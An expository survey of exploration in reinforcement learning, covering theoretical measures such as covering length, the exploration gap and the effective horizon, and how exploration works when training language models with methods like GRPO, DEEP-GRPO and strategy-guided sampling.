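Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, study an agent that acts at random for a fixed number of steps and then acts greedily. The *covering length* of a task is the number of random steps an agent needs, from any starting point, to have an even chance of trying every action in every state. An older theorem by Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour bounds the learning time of Q-learning by a polynomial in the covering length, so a random walk is enough to learn in polynomial time if the covering length is itself polynomial in the size of the task.

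Liu and Brunskill prove that the covering length is at most

8A ln(4SA) × [ 2 ln(2/φ_min) / ln(2/(2 − λ)) + 1 ] × Σ over s of 1/φ(s).

Here φ(s) is the long-run share of time a random walker spends in state s, and φ_min is the smallest such share. λ is small if the task has a bottleneck. Suppose a single doorway connects two rooms of 50 cells each, and the walker chooses among four directions. It then stays in a room for 200 steps on average before crossing to the other. Such a bottleneck slows exploration, but not exponentially.

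The shares φ(s) can make a much larger difference. On an open 10 × 10 grid, the walker spends 1% of its time in each cell. In a combination lock with 20 states and two actions, it spends about one step in a million in the last state, and each additional state halves that share. An agent that knew the combination could reach the last state in 19 steps, so a short route to every state doesn't mean a random walk will find it.

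The formula shows which tasks take polynomial time, but it greatly overstates that time. For the 10 × 10 grid, it gives about two billion steps, while a random walker needs only thousands.

Liu and Brunskill also give a condition that is easier to check. A task has *locally symmetric actions* if, for any two states, the actions that lead from one to the other match those that lead back, with the same probabilities. Random walks in such tasks don't drift away from any state, so every φ(s) is reasonably large. Most grid worlds satisfy the condition. The Atari game Pong roughly satisfies it too, if the game is described only by the angle at which the ball arrives. Pong restarts after each point, but from positions spread more evenly over the game than in Montezuma's Revenge, where death returns the player to the start, as a mistake does in the lock.

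*ETGL-DDPG* (2024) uses the same criterion to prove that a variant of epsilon-greedy learns in polynomial time. The variant explores with action sequences that last several steps, and the proof requires each sequence to have a probability at least on the order of 1/(SA).

Covering length does not depend on rewards. An agent may not need to see most states, and small rewards along the way may lead it to the states it does need.

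### The exploration gap

To give up the policy it currently considers best, an agent needs data showing that another policy is better (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022, *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*). The better policy doesn't have to be optimal, and an agent that adds noise to its actions will find it sooner if it differs from the current policy in only a few actions.

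Let π be the current policy, π̃ the same policy with noise added, and μₕ(s, a; π) the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h. Total rewards lie between 0 and 1. In a tabular task, the *exploration gap* of π is

α(π) = max over π′ and c ≥ 1 of [ V(π′) − V(π) ] / √c,

where, for every state, action and step,

μₕ(s, a; π′) ≤ c μₕ(s, a; π̃) and μₕ(s, a; π) ≤ c μₕ(s, a; π̃).

The numerator is how much the rival policy π′ improves on the current policy. c limits how much rarer the relevant moves can be in the agent's noisy data than under π′ or π. A large improvement that requires a policy far from the current one can therefore count for less than a small improvement nearby.

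If the robot with three rooms currently goes left everywhere, it earns 3, and the only better policy goes right three times and earns 10. With ε = 0.1, the noisy policy goes right three times with probability 0.05³, or once in 8,000 episodes on average, so c is 8,000. After dividing rewards by 10, the improvement is 0.7 and α is about 0.008.

Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes in which the agent's greedy policy is still poor is at most of the order of

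H²d/α²,

where α is the smallest gap of any such policy. The number d measures how complex the agent's value functions are, and is at most about SA for a table. The bound leaves out logarithms, one of which is large: the logarithm of the number of distinguishable value functions is itself about SAH for a table. They also construct tabular tasks in which epsilon-greedy needs at least on the order of S/α² episodes, so no better analysis could remove the dependence on 1/α².

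Epsilon-greedy takes every action with probability at least ε/A, so no sequence of H actions is more than (A/ε)ᴴ times rarer than under a policy that always chooses it. In the worst case, therefore,

α ≥ (ε/A)^(H/2) × (V* − V(π)),

and 1/α² can grow exponentially with H. At the other extreme are tasks in which actions earn rewards but have no effect on the next state. An agent then needs only one exploratory action at a time, and α is at least √(ε/A) × (V* − V(π)) however long the episode is. Such a task is a series of bandits, for which noise was enough from the start. The exponential factor also disappears if actions do affect the next state but only slightly, so that no action makes any next state more than 1 + 1/H times as likely as another action does.

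A short covering length guarantees a large gap, because an agent that regularly tries everything will also try what a better policy does. The converse is false because α also depends on rewards.

### Breadcrumbs that help and breadcrumbs that mislead

Dann and colleagues compare three versions of a grid in which an agent has 13 steps to reach a goal, just enough for a direct trip. The moves and the best policy are the same in all three, so covering length cannot tell them apart. Only the rewards differ:

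- In the first version, only the goal gives a reward.
- In the second, breadcrumbs lie every B steps along the shortest path. Each gives a reward of 1/(2H), or 1/26, the first time the agent reaches it.
- In the third, the breadcrumbs lead to a different corner.

The table uses four actions, ε = 0.1 and B = 3.

| Rewards | Smallest gap α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | ½ (ε/A)^(H/2) | 3 × 10²¹ |
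| Helpful breadcrumbs | at least (1/2H)(ε/A)^(B/2) | at most 4 × 10⁷ |
| Misleading breadcrumbs | ½ (ε/A)^(H/2) | 3 × 10²¹ |

With helpful breadcrumbs, any suboptimal policy misses a breadcrumb or the goal that the agent could reach by changing at most three actions. Even if the agent's estimates are wrong at all three, random exploration picks the right actions about once in (A/ε)³ = 64,000 tries. The theorem's bound of 40 million is larger by a factor of about 26² because it allows for noisy data, in which a reward of 1/26 is hard to detect. This grid is deterministic, so one visit is enough to detect the reward, and the bound is pessimistic.

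The spacing between breadcrumbs matters more than their number. The upper limit on 1/α² rises from about 27,000 with a breadcrumb at every step to about 3 × 10¹² with one every six steps.

Misleading intermediate rewards also speed up learning at first. Until the agent has collected them all, it can improve its policy with only a few changes. After that, almost every action on the way to the real goal looks wrong, and the agent is as badly off as it would be without these rewards. Frequent rewards therefore help only if following them brings the agent closer to the best policy.

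The best ε also depends on the spacing. With a larger ε, the agent finds the next breadcrumb sooner but loses up to εH in reward every episode. With the best ε, Dann and colleagues' bound on regret after K episodes grows as K^(B/(B+1)), or K^(3/4) for B = 3. Their bound for the worst tasks with 13 steps grows as K^(14/15), almost as fast as if the agent lost a fixed amount every episode.

### Learning from the results of random play

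Laidlaw and colleagues tested which measures predict the success of agents with neural networks. They built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic MDPs from common benchmarks, and computed the complete table of states, moves and rewards for each. Of these, 67 are based on Atari games, 55 are Procgen levels and 33 are MiniGrid mazes. Some tables have tens of millions of states, even though episodes last only 10 to 200 steps.

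They used these tables to calculate the Q-values of a policy that always acts at random. In about two thirds of the tasks (104), an agent acts optimally if it takes the action with the highest of these Q-values in every state.

The robot with three rooms shows how this can happen. If it acts at random after its first step, it earns 2.75 on average by going right first and 1.75 by going left first. Random actions rarely reach the reward of 10 in the store, but they reach it often enough to raise the average for going right above the average for going left. Comparing averages in the same way also gives the correct action in the corridor and in the store.

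The next table shows how the property relates to the success of PPO, the policy-gradient method, within five million steps.

| Acting greedily on random play's Q-values | PPO finds the best policy | PPO fails |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks with the property and 29% of those without it. It can fail despite the property when the differences between Q-values are tiny. In a combination lock, the correct first action has a higher value under random play than any other, but only by A^−(H−1), which is too small for an agent to measure in practice.

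Laidlaw and colleagues turned the property into an algorithm called GORP, for "greedy over random policy". It settles the actions of an episode one at a time, starting with the first:

1. It lists every sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, it runs m episodes. In each, it repeats the actions already settled, then follows the sequence, then acts at random to the end.
3. It averages the total rewards and settles on the first action of the best sequence.

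This takes H²Aᵏm steps in all. The *effective horizon* combines k and m into a single number,

Hₑ = k + log_A m,

using whichever values give GORP an even chance of success at the lowest cost. The total is then H²A^(Hₑ), so learning time is exponential in the effective horizon instead of the full one.

With three rooms, k = 1 is enough. With five rooms and five steps, random play reaches the reward of 10 in the store so rarely that going left from the dock looks better. The robot has to compare all sequences of four actions before going right looks better, by 5 to 4.5. In a 50 × 50 deep sea with treasure, going right once and then acting at random earns about −0.0004 on average, against 0 for going left. The average for going right becomes positive only after 44 right moves in a row, so GORP would have to compare 2⁴⁴ sequences, or about 18 trillion. The deep sea is therefore also hard when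 measured by its effective horizon.

A long delay before the reward does not by itself make a task hard. Suppose each correct action earns a reward of 1 until the first mistake, after which no action earns anything. Giving the whole sum at the end of the episode leaves the effective horizon the same, because a correct first action still raises the average total. A combination lock is hard because it gives no reward for a partly correct sequence.

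For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This gives an upper limit of about 180 million steps, compared with 10²⁵ for the worst task of that length. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

### How well the measures predict success

The following table compares bounds with the number of steps PPO needed. The correlation measures how well each bound ranks tasks by difficulty. The typical error is the median factor by which the bound differs from the true number, and the last column is the share of tasks for which the bound correctly predicts whether PPO succeeds. "Planning window" is a measure similar to the effective horizon, but it ignores all rewards after the first few steps.

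| Bound based on | Correlation | Typical error | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Optimistic exploration (SAH) | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 1 × 10⁵ | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

DQN's learning times predicted PPO's about as well as the effective horizon did, with a correlation of 0.77. Covering length predicted them poorly because an agent can often ignore most of the states.

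Laidlaw and colleagues left the exploration gap α out of this comparison. It is hard to calculate, and they argue that its bounds are often vacuous. In their example, one route earns H and another, with no actions in common, earns H − 1. An agent on the second route would have to change every action to do better, so with two actions to choose from at each step, α is about 2^(−H/2). When H = 20, 1/α² is about a million, whereas GORP needs only about 800 steps. An epsilon-greedy agent might never settle on the second route. That depends partly on its starting values, and Dann and colleagues deliberately made no assumptions about those, so their theory cannot rule it out. Their measure therefore describes how an agent can get stuck but may greatly overstate how often this happens.

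The evidence for the effective horizon has limits. BRIDGE contains only short episodes, and its version of Montezuma's Revenge stops after 15 steps. Benchmarks also tend to consist of tasks on which existing methods make some progress, so the two-thirds share may not hold for new problems. Nobody can calculate the effective horizon for full-length Atari games, but GORP did better than both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and better than one of them in three more.

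GORP repeats fixed sequences of actions, which works only if the task responds the same way each time. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) replaced GORP's averages with a neural network that predicts the results of random play from the current state. They tested this method, SQIRL, on versions of the 155 tasks in which the previous action repeats 25% of the time. Acting greedily on random play's Q-values was still nearly optimal in more than half of them. PPO solved 96 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve.

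This suggests that PPO and DQN often succeed because random play already contains the information they need. SQIRL is not a practical replacement because k and m had to be tuned separately for each task.

### What reward shaping changes

*Reward shaping* adds rewards to make a task easier to learn. Breadcrumbs are one example, and they can mislead. A safer form, *potential-based* shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds

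Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Φ is zero at the start and end of every episode, these additions cancel out, so every policy earns the same total as before and the best policy stays the best.

For the same reason, this kind of shaping leaves α unchanged in a tabular task. Dann and colleagues attribute its practical benefits to the agent's starting values. Their example is a tree with two branches at every step and a reward of 1 at a single leaf. With this reward, epsilon-greedy takes exponential time to learn even when its estimates start at 0. The shaped version gives a reward of 1 for a correct first action and −1 for the first mistake after that. Estimates that all start at 0 are now optimistic, so an untried action looks better than a known mistake, and epsilon-greedy finds the leaf after about H/ε episodes. If the estimates start at −1 instead, untried actions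 look no better than mistakes, and learning again takes exponential time.

Under the same conditions, shaping cannot help GORP either. It adds the same constant, −Φ(s), to the return of every episode that continues from state s, so comparisons between actions don't change. The effective horizon can change if episodes can end in states where Φ is not zero, for example when time runs out near the goal.

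Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO and DQN on 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid mazes. Changes in the effective horizon correlated with changes in learning time at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The predicted changes were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, although the researchers consider them accurate. Predicting no change gave typical errors of only 1.3 and 1.9. The effective horizon is therefore somewhat useful for predicting which shaped rewards help most, but of little use for predicting how much they help.

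### Demonstrations and many tasks at once

Demonstrations change the policy the agent explores around. In a ten-state lock with four actions, if an agent has learned from human examples to choose the correct action 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in nine attempts, compared with once in a million for random play. In GORP, the designer can replace random play with a policy trained on human data or on a similar task. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from such policies in 82 of their tasks and found that the recalculated effective horizon predicted how this changed learning time, while covering length gave very inaccurate predictions.

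Policies for other tasks can play the same role. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) considers a hallway with N tasks, whose goals lie 1, 2, ..., N steps from the start. In each round, the agent runs one episode of every task. For each episode, it picks a random task and follows that task's current policy throughout, with epsilon-greedy noise added.

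Suppose the agent can already reach the goal 49 steps away. If it follows that policy in the task with the goal at 50 steps, it needs only one exploratory step at the end. Xu and colleagues set the exploration rate at step h to 1/(h + 1). The agent then completes the first 49 steps without exploring with probability

1/2 × 2/3 × … × 49/50 = 1/50,

and explores at step 50 with probability 1/51. Allowing for the choice of policy and for exploratory moves in the wrong direction, it succeeds about once in 255,000 rounds. Adding up the waits for all 50 goals gives at most about 4.4 million rounds of 50 episodes each. With only the farthest goal, and episodes just long enough to reach it, random exploration would take about 10¹⁵ episodes.

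Xu and colleagues generalise this with a multitask version of α. For a sufficiently varied set of M tabular tasks, this α is at least of the order of 1/√(AMH), so 1/α² no longer grows exponentially with H. The designer then doesn't have to plan the exploration, but does have to supply a separate task for every state and step, which means 2,500 tasks for 50 states and 50 steps.

A *curriculum*, which presents tasks in a chosen order, can save some of this effort by concentrating on tasks just beyond what the agent can do. Xu and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated two-legged walker on stumps of different heights. It mastered 28 of 121 test courses after training on low stumps, 42 after medium ones and 12 after high ones. An existing program that chooses a curriculum automatically also tended to choose medium heights. The results varied widely between runs, and the experiment compared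 choices of training tasks, not methods of exploration.

### Tasks that need no exploration

In some tasks, an agent can learn everything it needs no matter which actions it takes. For example, a shop that decides each day how much to order knows its costs and prices and is uncertain only about demand. If its orders don't affect demand and it sees each day's full demand, it can calculate afterwards what any other order would have earned. It therefore doesn't face the partial feedback that makes exploration necessary.

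Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* that a purely greedy agent does well in such tasks. Its regret after K episodes is at most on the order of H²X√K, where X is the number of values the outside factor can take. This bound doesn't depend on the number of stock levels or possible orders. They also prove that the guarantee fails if the agent doesn't know how its actions affect its own state or reward, since a greedy agent may then keep losing the same amount in every episode. A shop that saw only its sales would have a similar problem, because after a small order it couldn't see how much demand it had failed to meet.

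Randomness in the agent's policy can also be enough if something maintains it. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies bandits in which the agent sees a description of the situation before each choice and is penalized for straying from a random reference policy. If the penalty is strong, the agent needs no exploration bonus, and its regret grows only as a power of log K. As the penalty weakens, the policy becomes less random, and deliberate exploration can give a better guarantee.

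### Judging a task in advance

A designer can rarely calculate α or the effective horizon, because both require the full table of the task. But the ideas behind them lead to some rough tests.

The easiest way to check whether random exploration is enough is to let an agent act at random and look at the rewards. If 10,000 episodes all earn nothing, the chance of a reward is probably below 3 in 10,000 per episode. If rewards do appear, the designer can fix the first action, continue at random and compare the average rewards, as GORP does. For the robot at the dock, the averages are 2.75 and 1.75, and after about 75 episodes per action the difference between them is twice its standard error. The designer can then repeat the comparison from later states. If the differences stay clear and choosing the better actions leads to good policies, simple noise is probably enough.

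The next test, for an agent that has stopped improving, is to estimate how many actions it would have to change within one episode to increase its total reward. If this number is B, random exploration takes about (A/ε)ᴮ episodes to make all the changes together. With A = 4 available actions, ε = 0.1 and a thousand simulated episodes per second, four changes take about 43 minutes, five take 28 hours and six take 47 days.

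More noise shortens this wait but makes it harder for the agent to carry out what it has already learned. At ε = 0.5, six changes take only about four minutes if they come at the start of an episode. If they come after 50 learned actions, the agent completes those 50 in fewer than one in ten billion episodes, compared with one in 49 at ε = 0.1. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent that got stuck in poor policies while learning to tune another algorithm. The researchers tried values of ε from 0.2 to 0.5, then shifted the rewards, which can make starting values optimistic. In language models, *POPE* (2026) found that adding randomness to the choice of each token made few additional hard problems solvable.

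A task is also much more likely to need deep exploration if every mistake sends the agent back to the same starting point, as in the combination lock.

These tests cannot rule out an undiscovered reward, because random play in a large deep sea almost never reveals what the chest holds. If random play shows no useful differences, the designer has to use other knowledge of the task to judge whether a distant reward is likely enough to justify searching for it.

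## Exploration in the training of language models

A language model begins reinforcement learning with extensive knowledge from learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, so even its random choices are mostly sensible. Developers let it attempt maths or programming tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. This works well on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds by chance. On harder tasks, the model is much like an agent in the deep sea, because it gets no reward until it has made many correct choices in a row.

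### Text as a sequence of actions

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this as an MDP:

- The state is the prompt together with the text written so far.
- An action is the choice of the next token, which simply joins the end of the text.
- The reward is usually 0 until the end, and then, for example, 1 for a correct answer.
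- The policy is the model itself, and an episode is one complete answer.

Every sequence of tokens leads to its own state, so the states form a tree. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid a search of such a tree that grows exponentially with the length of the text. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10²²³⁹ texts of 500 tokens. Learning is possible only because the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, assigns nearly all its probability to a tiny part of this tree.

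The model samples tokens using the Boltzmann exploration formula with temperature τ, but with its own token scores in place of Q-values. It makes a separate random draw for every token, so this sampling is a form of dithering. One helpful difference from dithering in a table is that the state includes everything the model has written, so a model that happens to write "we use induction" will probably carry on with induction. An early random choice can therefore persist through a whole answer, although the model doesn't make that choice in order to learn something.

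Raising the sampling temperature τ can make a solution less likely to be found. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens at every step, and a solution needs one unusual token, which the model picks 1% of the time at τ = 1, and 50 routine ones, each of which it picks 99% of the time. The model then writes this solution in 0.6% of its attempts. At τ = 2 it picks the unusual token 9% of the time, but it picks each routine token only 91% of the time, so it writes the whole solution in 0.08% of its attempts.

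### When a group of samples teaches nothing

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a common policy-gradient method for language models. For each prompt it samples a group of answers and gives answer i the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

It then makes tokens more likely if they come from answers with a positive advantage, and less likely if they come from the other answers. If one answer out of 16 is correct, that answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and the rest have −0.26, so a single success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the rewards contribute no gradient.

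Now suppose a correct answer has probability 10⁻⁴. A group of 16 contains one with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁶ ≈ 0.16%,

so on average the model needs 625 groups, or 10,000 answers, to find its first success. Solutions this rare are easy to come by. A solution of 20 steps, each of which the model gets right 63% of the time, has a probability of 10⁻⁴, and one of 40 such steps has a probability of 10⁻⁸.

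The model can still improve on such a problem indirectly, because training on easier problems updates the same network. But the hard problem itself contributes nothing to training until one of the model's attempts succeeds.

### Why the base model has to cover good answers

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that when the base model almost never writes the right answers, a better exploration method can find them without grading many answers, but not without sampling many. The paper counts graded and sampled answers separately, since grading may take a person or a slow proof checker, whereas sampling takes only computing.

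They measure coverage by

C = the largest value, over prompts x and answers y, of π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

where π_ref is the base model and π\* the best policy. A large C means poor coverage. "Best" here means the highest average reward after subtracting β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the base model. This best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Take a single correct answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴ and a reward of 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes it 69% of the time and C is about 6,900. With β = 0.2 the penalty is so strong that even the best policy writes it only 1.5% of the time, and C is 146.

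Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on computation that depends on coverage. With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough features, there are tasks where any algorithm must draw on the order of C samples, or exp(1/(2β)) if that is smaller, unless it grades at least an eighth of all possible answers. In these tasks, one good answer is hidden among the possible answers. An algorithm can sample from the base model until the good answer appears, which takes about C draws, or it can guess how to adjust the model to make that answer likely, but the number of adjustments to try grows exponentially with the number of features.

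The number of answers that must be graded has no such lower bound. Standard methods grade whatever they happen to sample, so they may also have to grade about C answers. An algorithm that explores deliberately can succeed with a number of graded answers that depends on the features and not on C.

*SpannerSampling*, the algorithm Foster and colleagues propose, combines few gradings with a feasible amount of computing. It describes each answer by d features and judges how new a pair of answers is from the difference φ between their features:

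novelty = √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ), with Σ = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over the pairs graded so far.

If every pair belonged to one of d separate kinds, the novelty of a kind would be about 1/√n after n gradings, the same as a count bonus. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model and grades only those whose novelty is above a threshold.
2. It fits a reward model to the graded pairs.
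3. It samples from the base model again and keeps answers with a probability that rises with their predicted reward. Where the novelty is still above the threshold, it ignores the prediction.
4. It grades the answers it keeps, refits the reward model and repeats from step 3.

To come within α of the best policy, the algorithm has to grade on the order of d²/(β min{α, β}) answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of samples it needs is about C/β² times the square of that number. If good answers become ten times rarer, it needs up to ten times as many samples but no more grading. These formulas describe how the requirements grow and are not practical estimates. With d = 10 and α = β = 0.1, they give 10,000 gradings and 7 × 10¹³ samples. The policy it returns also takes a lot of computation to use, since producing one answer can take about C draws from the base model.

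The extra sampling is hard to avoid. Most exploration methods for language models change the training objective, for example by adding a bonus, and then sample from the trained model. Foster and colleagues prove that no method of this type can keep both grading and computing time polynomial in their setting, even if it is allowed time polynomial in exp(1/β). The proof relies on a standard conjecture about hard computational problems and assumes that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features. The result concerns the worst case, so a bonus may still help on ordinary tasks.

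### Covering tokens instead of whole answers

Coverage of whole answers is a much stronger requirement than coverage of single tokens. Suppose the base model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 at each of H steps, and the best policy always chooses it. The best policy's probability is then 2 times the base model's for each token, but 2ᴴ times for the whole answer, or about a million times for 20 tokens.

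Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose computing time depends on the largest ratio for a single token. It explores turn by turn, and because text can resume from any earlier point, it can return to a partial answer and try different continuations. It learns the last step first and works backwards, as the Bellman calculation does, while collecting a small set of informative partial answers.

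This needs a stronger assumption about the features. At every step, the best policy must equal the base model's token probabilities multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of known features, then rescaled. In effect, the features of a partial answer must show how promising it is. A reward that is linear in the features doesn't guarantee this. In a tree with one rewarding path and no useful features, a token ratio of 2 would not help. The bound is also much looser than the one for SpannerSampling, and Foster and colleagues call it a proof of concept. A "step" can be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof, because the bound doesn't depend on the number of actions.

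### Sharpening or discovery

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything it could not already do. They usually compare *pass@k* before and after training, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Its pass@1 is 10.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. If training raises A to 95% but lowers B to 0.01%, the model becomes more reliable on a single attempt, with pass@1 rising to 47.5%, but is less likely to solve both problems within 256 attempts, so pass@256 falls to 51%.

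Yang Yue and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that models trained with reinforcement learning wrote solutions the base models could already produce. The range of problems the trained models could solve often shrank during training. Six popular algorithms performed about equally. Training on a stronger model's answers, known as *distillation*, did add new abilities.

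Later results often agree. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. The trained model solved 19, and none of the ten that the base model had missed. The team cancelled a longer training run because of this result, though they had tested only 30 problems and had not tried the recipes designed for long training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school maths problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct. This is what we would expect from GRPO, since a group of 16 samples at that success rate almost always contains a correct answer. Problems with a success rate of 10⁻⁴ would rarely have been among the 29.

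The same work also reports contrary evidence. Short training mainly taught the model to format its answers, but another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% on a lenient measure. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to standard training, because the problems that most require new reasoning give no reward. It uses repeated sampling to separate problems the model can barely solve from those it never solves, and argues that training on problems in a suitable order can extend the range the model can solve.

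Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. The sampling formula gives every token some probability, so a base model could in principle write any text, and training can never add an answer that was strictly impossible. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes this point and adds that how much the limit matters depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. No one could draw enough samples to expect to see an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, so raising that probability to 1/2 would in practice be a discovery.

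Small changes in a model's decisions can greatly raise its success rate. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) intervenes on a base model to test rival explanations, and attributes RL's gain on hard competition problems to a few decisions that the base model would not make. If a solution depends on five decisions and the base model gets each right 10% of the time, the base model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. A model that gets each right 90% of the time succeeds in 59% of attempts.

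Pass@k can overstate reasoning ability, because a model can reach the correct final answer without correct reasoning. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 different random guesses would include the right one about a quarter of the time. Most of these experiments also use small open models and short training runs. On balance, they support Yue and colleagues' description of standard training but not a general limit on reinforcement learning. The methods below change how the model explores, and in several cases they have exceeded the base model's measured limit.

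### Keeping the choice of tokens varied

The simplest remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over several tokens. The entropy at a given point in the text is

−Σ over tokens v of P(v | s) log P(v | s),

where P(v | s) is the probability of token v after the text s. The entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token. The bonus slows the collapse onto a single way of answering, but it acts on each token separately and does nothing to coordinate them. As Yang and colleagues note, entropy is naturally higher where a model plans its next move than where it carries out a calculation, so a uniform bonus adds noise in many places where variety is useless. Newer versions target particular tokens.

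*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) compares several of these methods on six maths benchmarks. GRPO averaged 37.3%, and a version that adds entropy to the advantage averaged 38.1%. Two methods that restrain the tokens most responsible for the collapse averaged 38.3% and 38.5%, and the paper's own method, LAD, averaged 40.1%. LAD trains the model to give each answer a probability that reflects its advantage, instead of pushing all probability towards the best answer. In a test with 50 slot machines, including three groups of good ones, GRPO settled on a single machine, while LAD kept some probability on all three groups.

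These methods preserve options the model already has. On a set of coding problems, pass@16 was 51.3% with GRPO, 50.9% with the entropy advantage and 52.0% with LAD, so none of them greatly widened the range of problems the model could solve.

### Rewarding answers that differ as a whole

Two answers can use different words for the same idea. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, therefore compare answers by the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. They average these over an answer to get a single vector h and add the bonus

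b × hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over all answers in the group,

to the reward, where b sets the bonus's weight. It is the square of SpannerSampling's novelty measure, applied to single answers. If a group contained n answers of exactly one kind and the other kinds had nothing in common with it, each of those n would get b/(n + λ).

This bonus makes the rewards differ even if every answer in the group is wrong, so GRPO can still update the model. The update trains the model to write unusual answers, which may or may not bring it closer to a correct one. The bonus also compares answers only within the current group, so it doesn't account for what the model tried earlier in training.

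On AIME 2024, a model trained with the bonus solved as many problems within 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained model did within 256. Trained models usually solve fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts, but the bonus removed this gap on the tasks tested. Tuyls and colleagues also used the bonus without training, to pick a varied set of answers from a large pool before grading any. This improved grading efficiency by more than 50% on four benchmarks for one 14-billion-parameter model. Like SpannerSampling, the method reduces grading but still requires sampling the full pool.

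### Starting again from the middle of a failed answer

DEEP-GRPO returns to a promising place before it explores, much as Go-Explore does. Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, let the model write a normal group of answers first. For each failed answer, the algorithm picks one point, the *pivot*, and samples eight new continuations from there. With T possible points, it picks point t with probability proportional to

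(t/T)² × σ(w t/T + b),

where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and w and b are numbers it adjusts during training. The first factor favours late points, which the model rarely reaches from the start by a correct route. The second estimates how often a continuation from that depth still succeeds, which tends to fall as errors accumulate.

For the 20-step solution with a probability of 10⁻⁴, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of including one with the first ten steps right. Continuations from that point complete the remaining ten steps 1% of the time, so eight of them include a success 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.08% for eight fresh answers. If the model then masters the second half, the whole solution becomes a hundred times more likely, and ordinary groups begin to contain successes. In practice, the algorithm does not identify which failed answers began well, so some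 of its continuations start from hopeless ones.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GRPO scored 64.1% with eight answers per group and 66.2% with 64 answers, while DEEP-GRPO scored 67.7%. With the same training time, eight continuations from one pivot also worked better than four from each of two pivots. The next table shows pass@k for the same 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Model | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
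|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.8 | 82.0 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| GRPO | 78.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| DEEP-GRPO | 82.2 | 88.9 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

GRPO falls behind the base model at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect, while DEEP-GRPO stays ahead of it. But DEEP-GRPO's lead narrows to 1.5 points at 128 attempts, so the base model might still catch up with more attempts.

### Choosing a strategy first

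A model can also explore by choosing a plan at random and then following it. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that write code, operate a phone, call software tools or tidy a simulated house. In the paper's method, SGE, the agent writes a short strategy in plain language before each action. SGE samples the strategy at a high temperature and everything after it at a lower one. During training, the agent also sees some of its earlier failed strategies and has to propose a different one.

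In the example with one unusual token and 50 routine ones, using a temperature of 2 for the unusual token alone raises the chance of the full solution from 0.6% to 5.5%. Szot and colleagues show a similar effect on a phone screen where the agent had to change a file's type through a drop-down menu. In 16 ordinary samples, the agent tapped slightly different spots on the file name, but with 16 strategies it tapped several parts of the dialogue box, including the menu.

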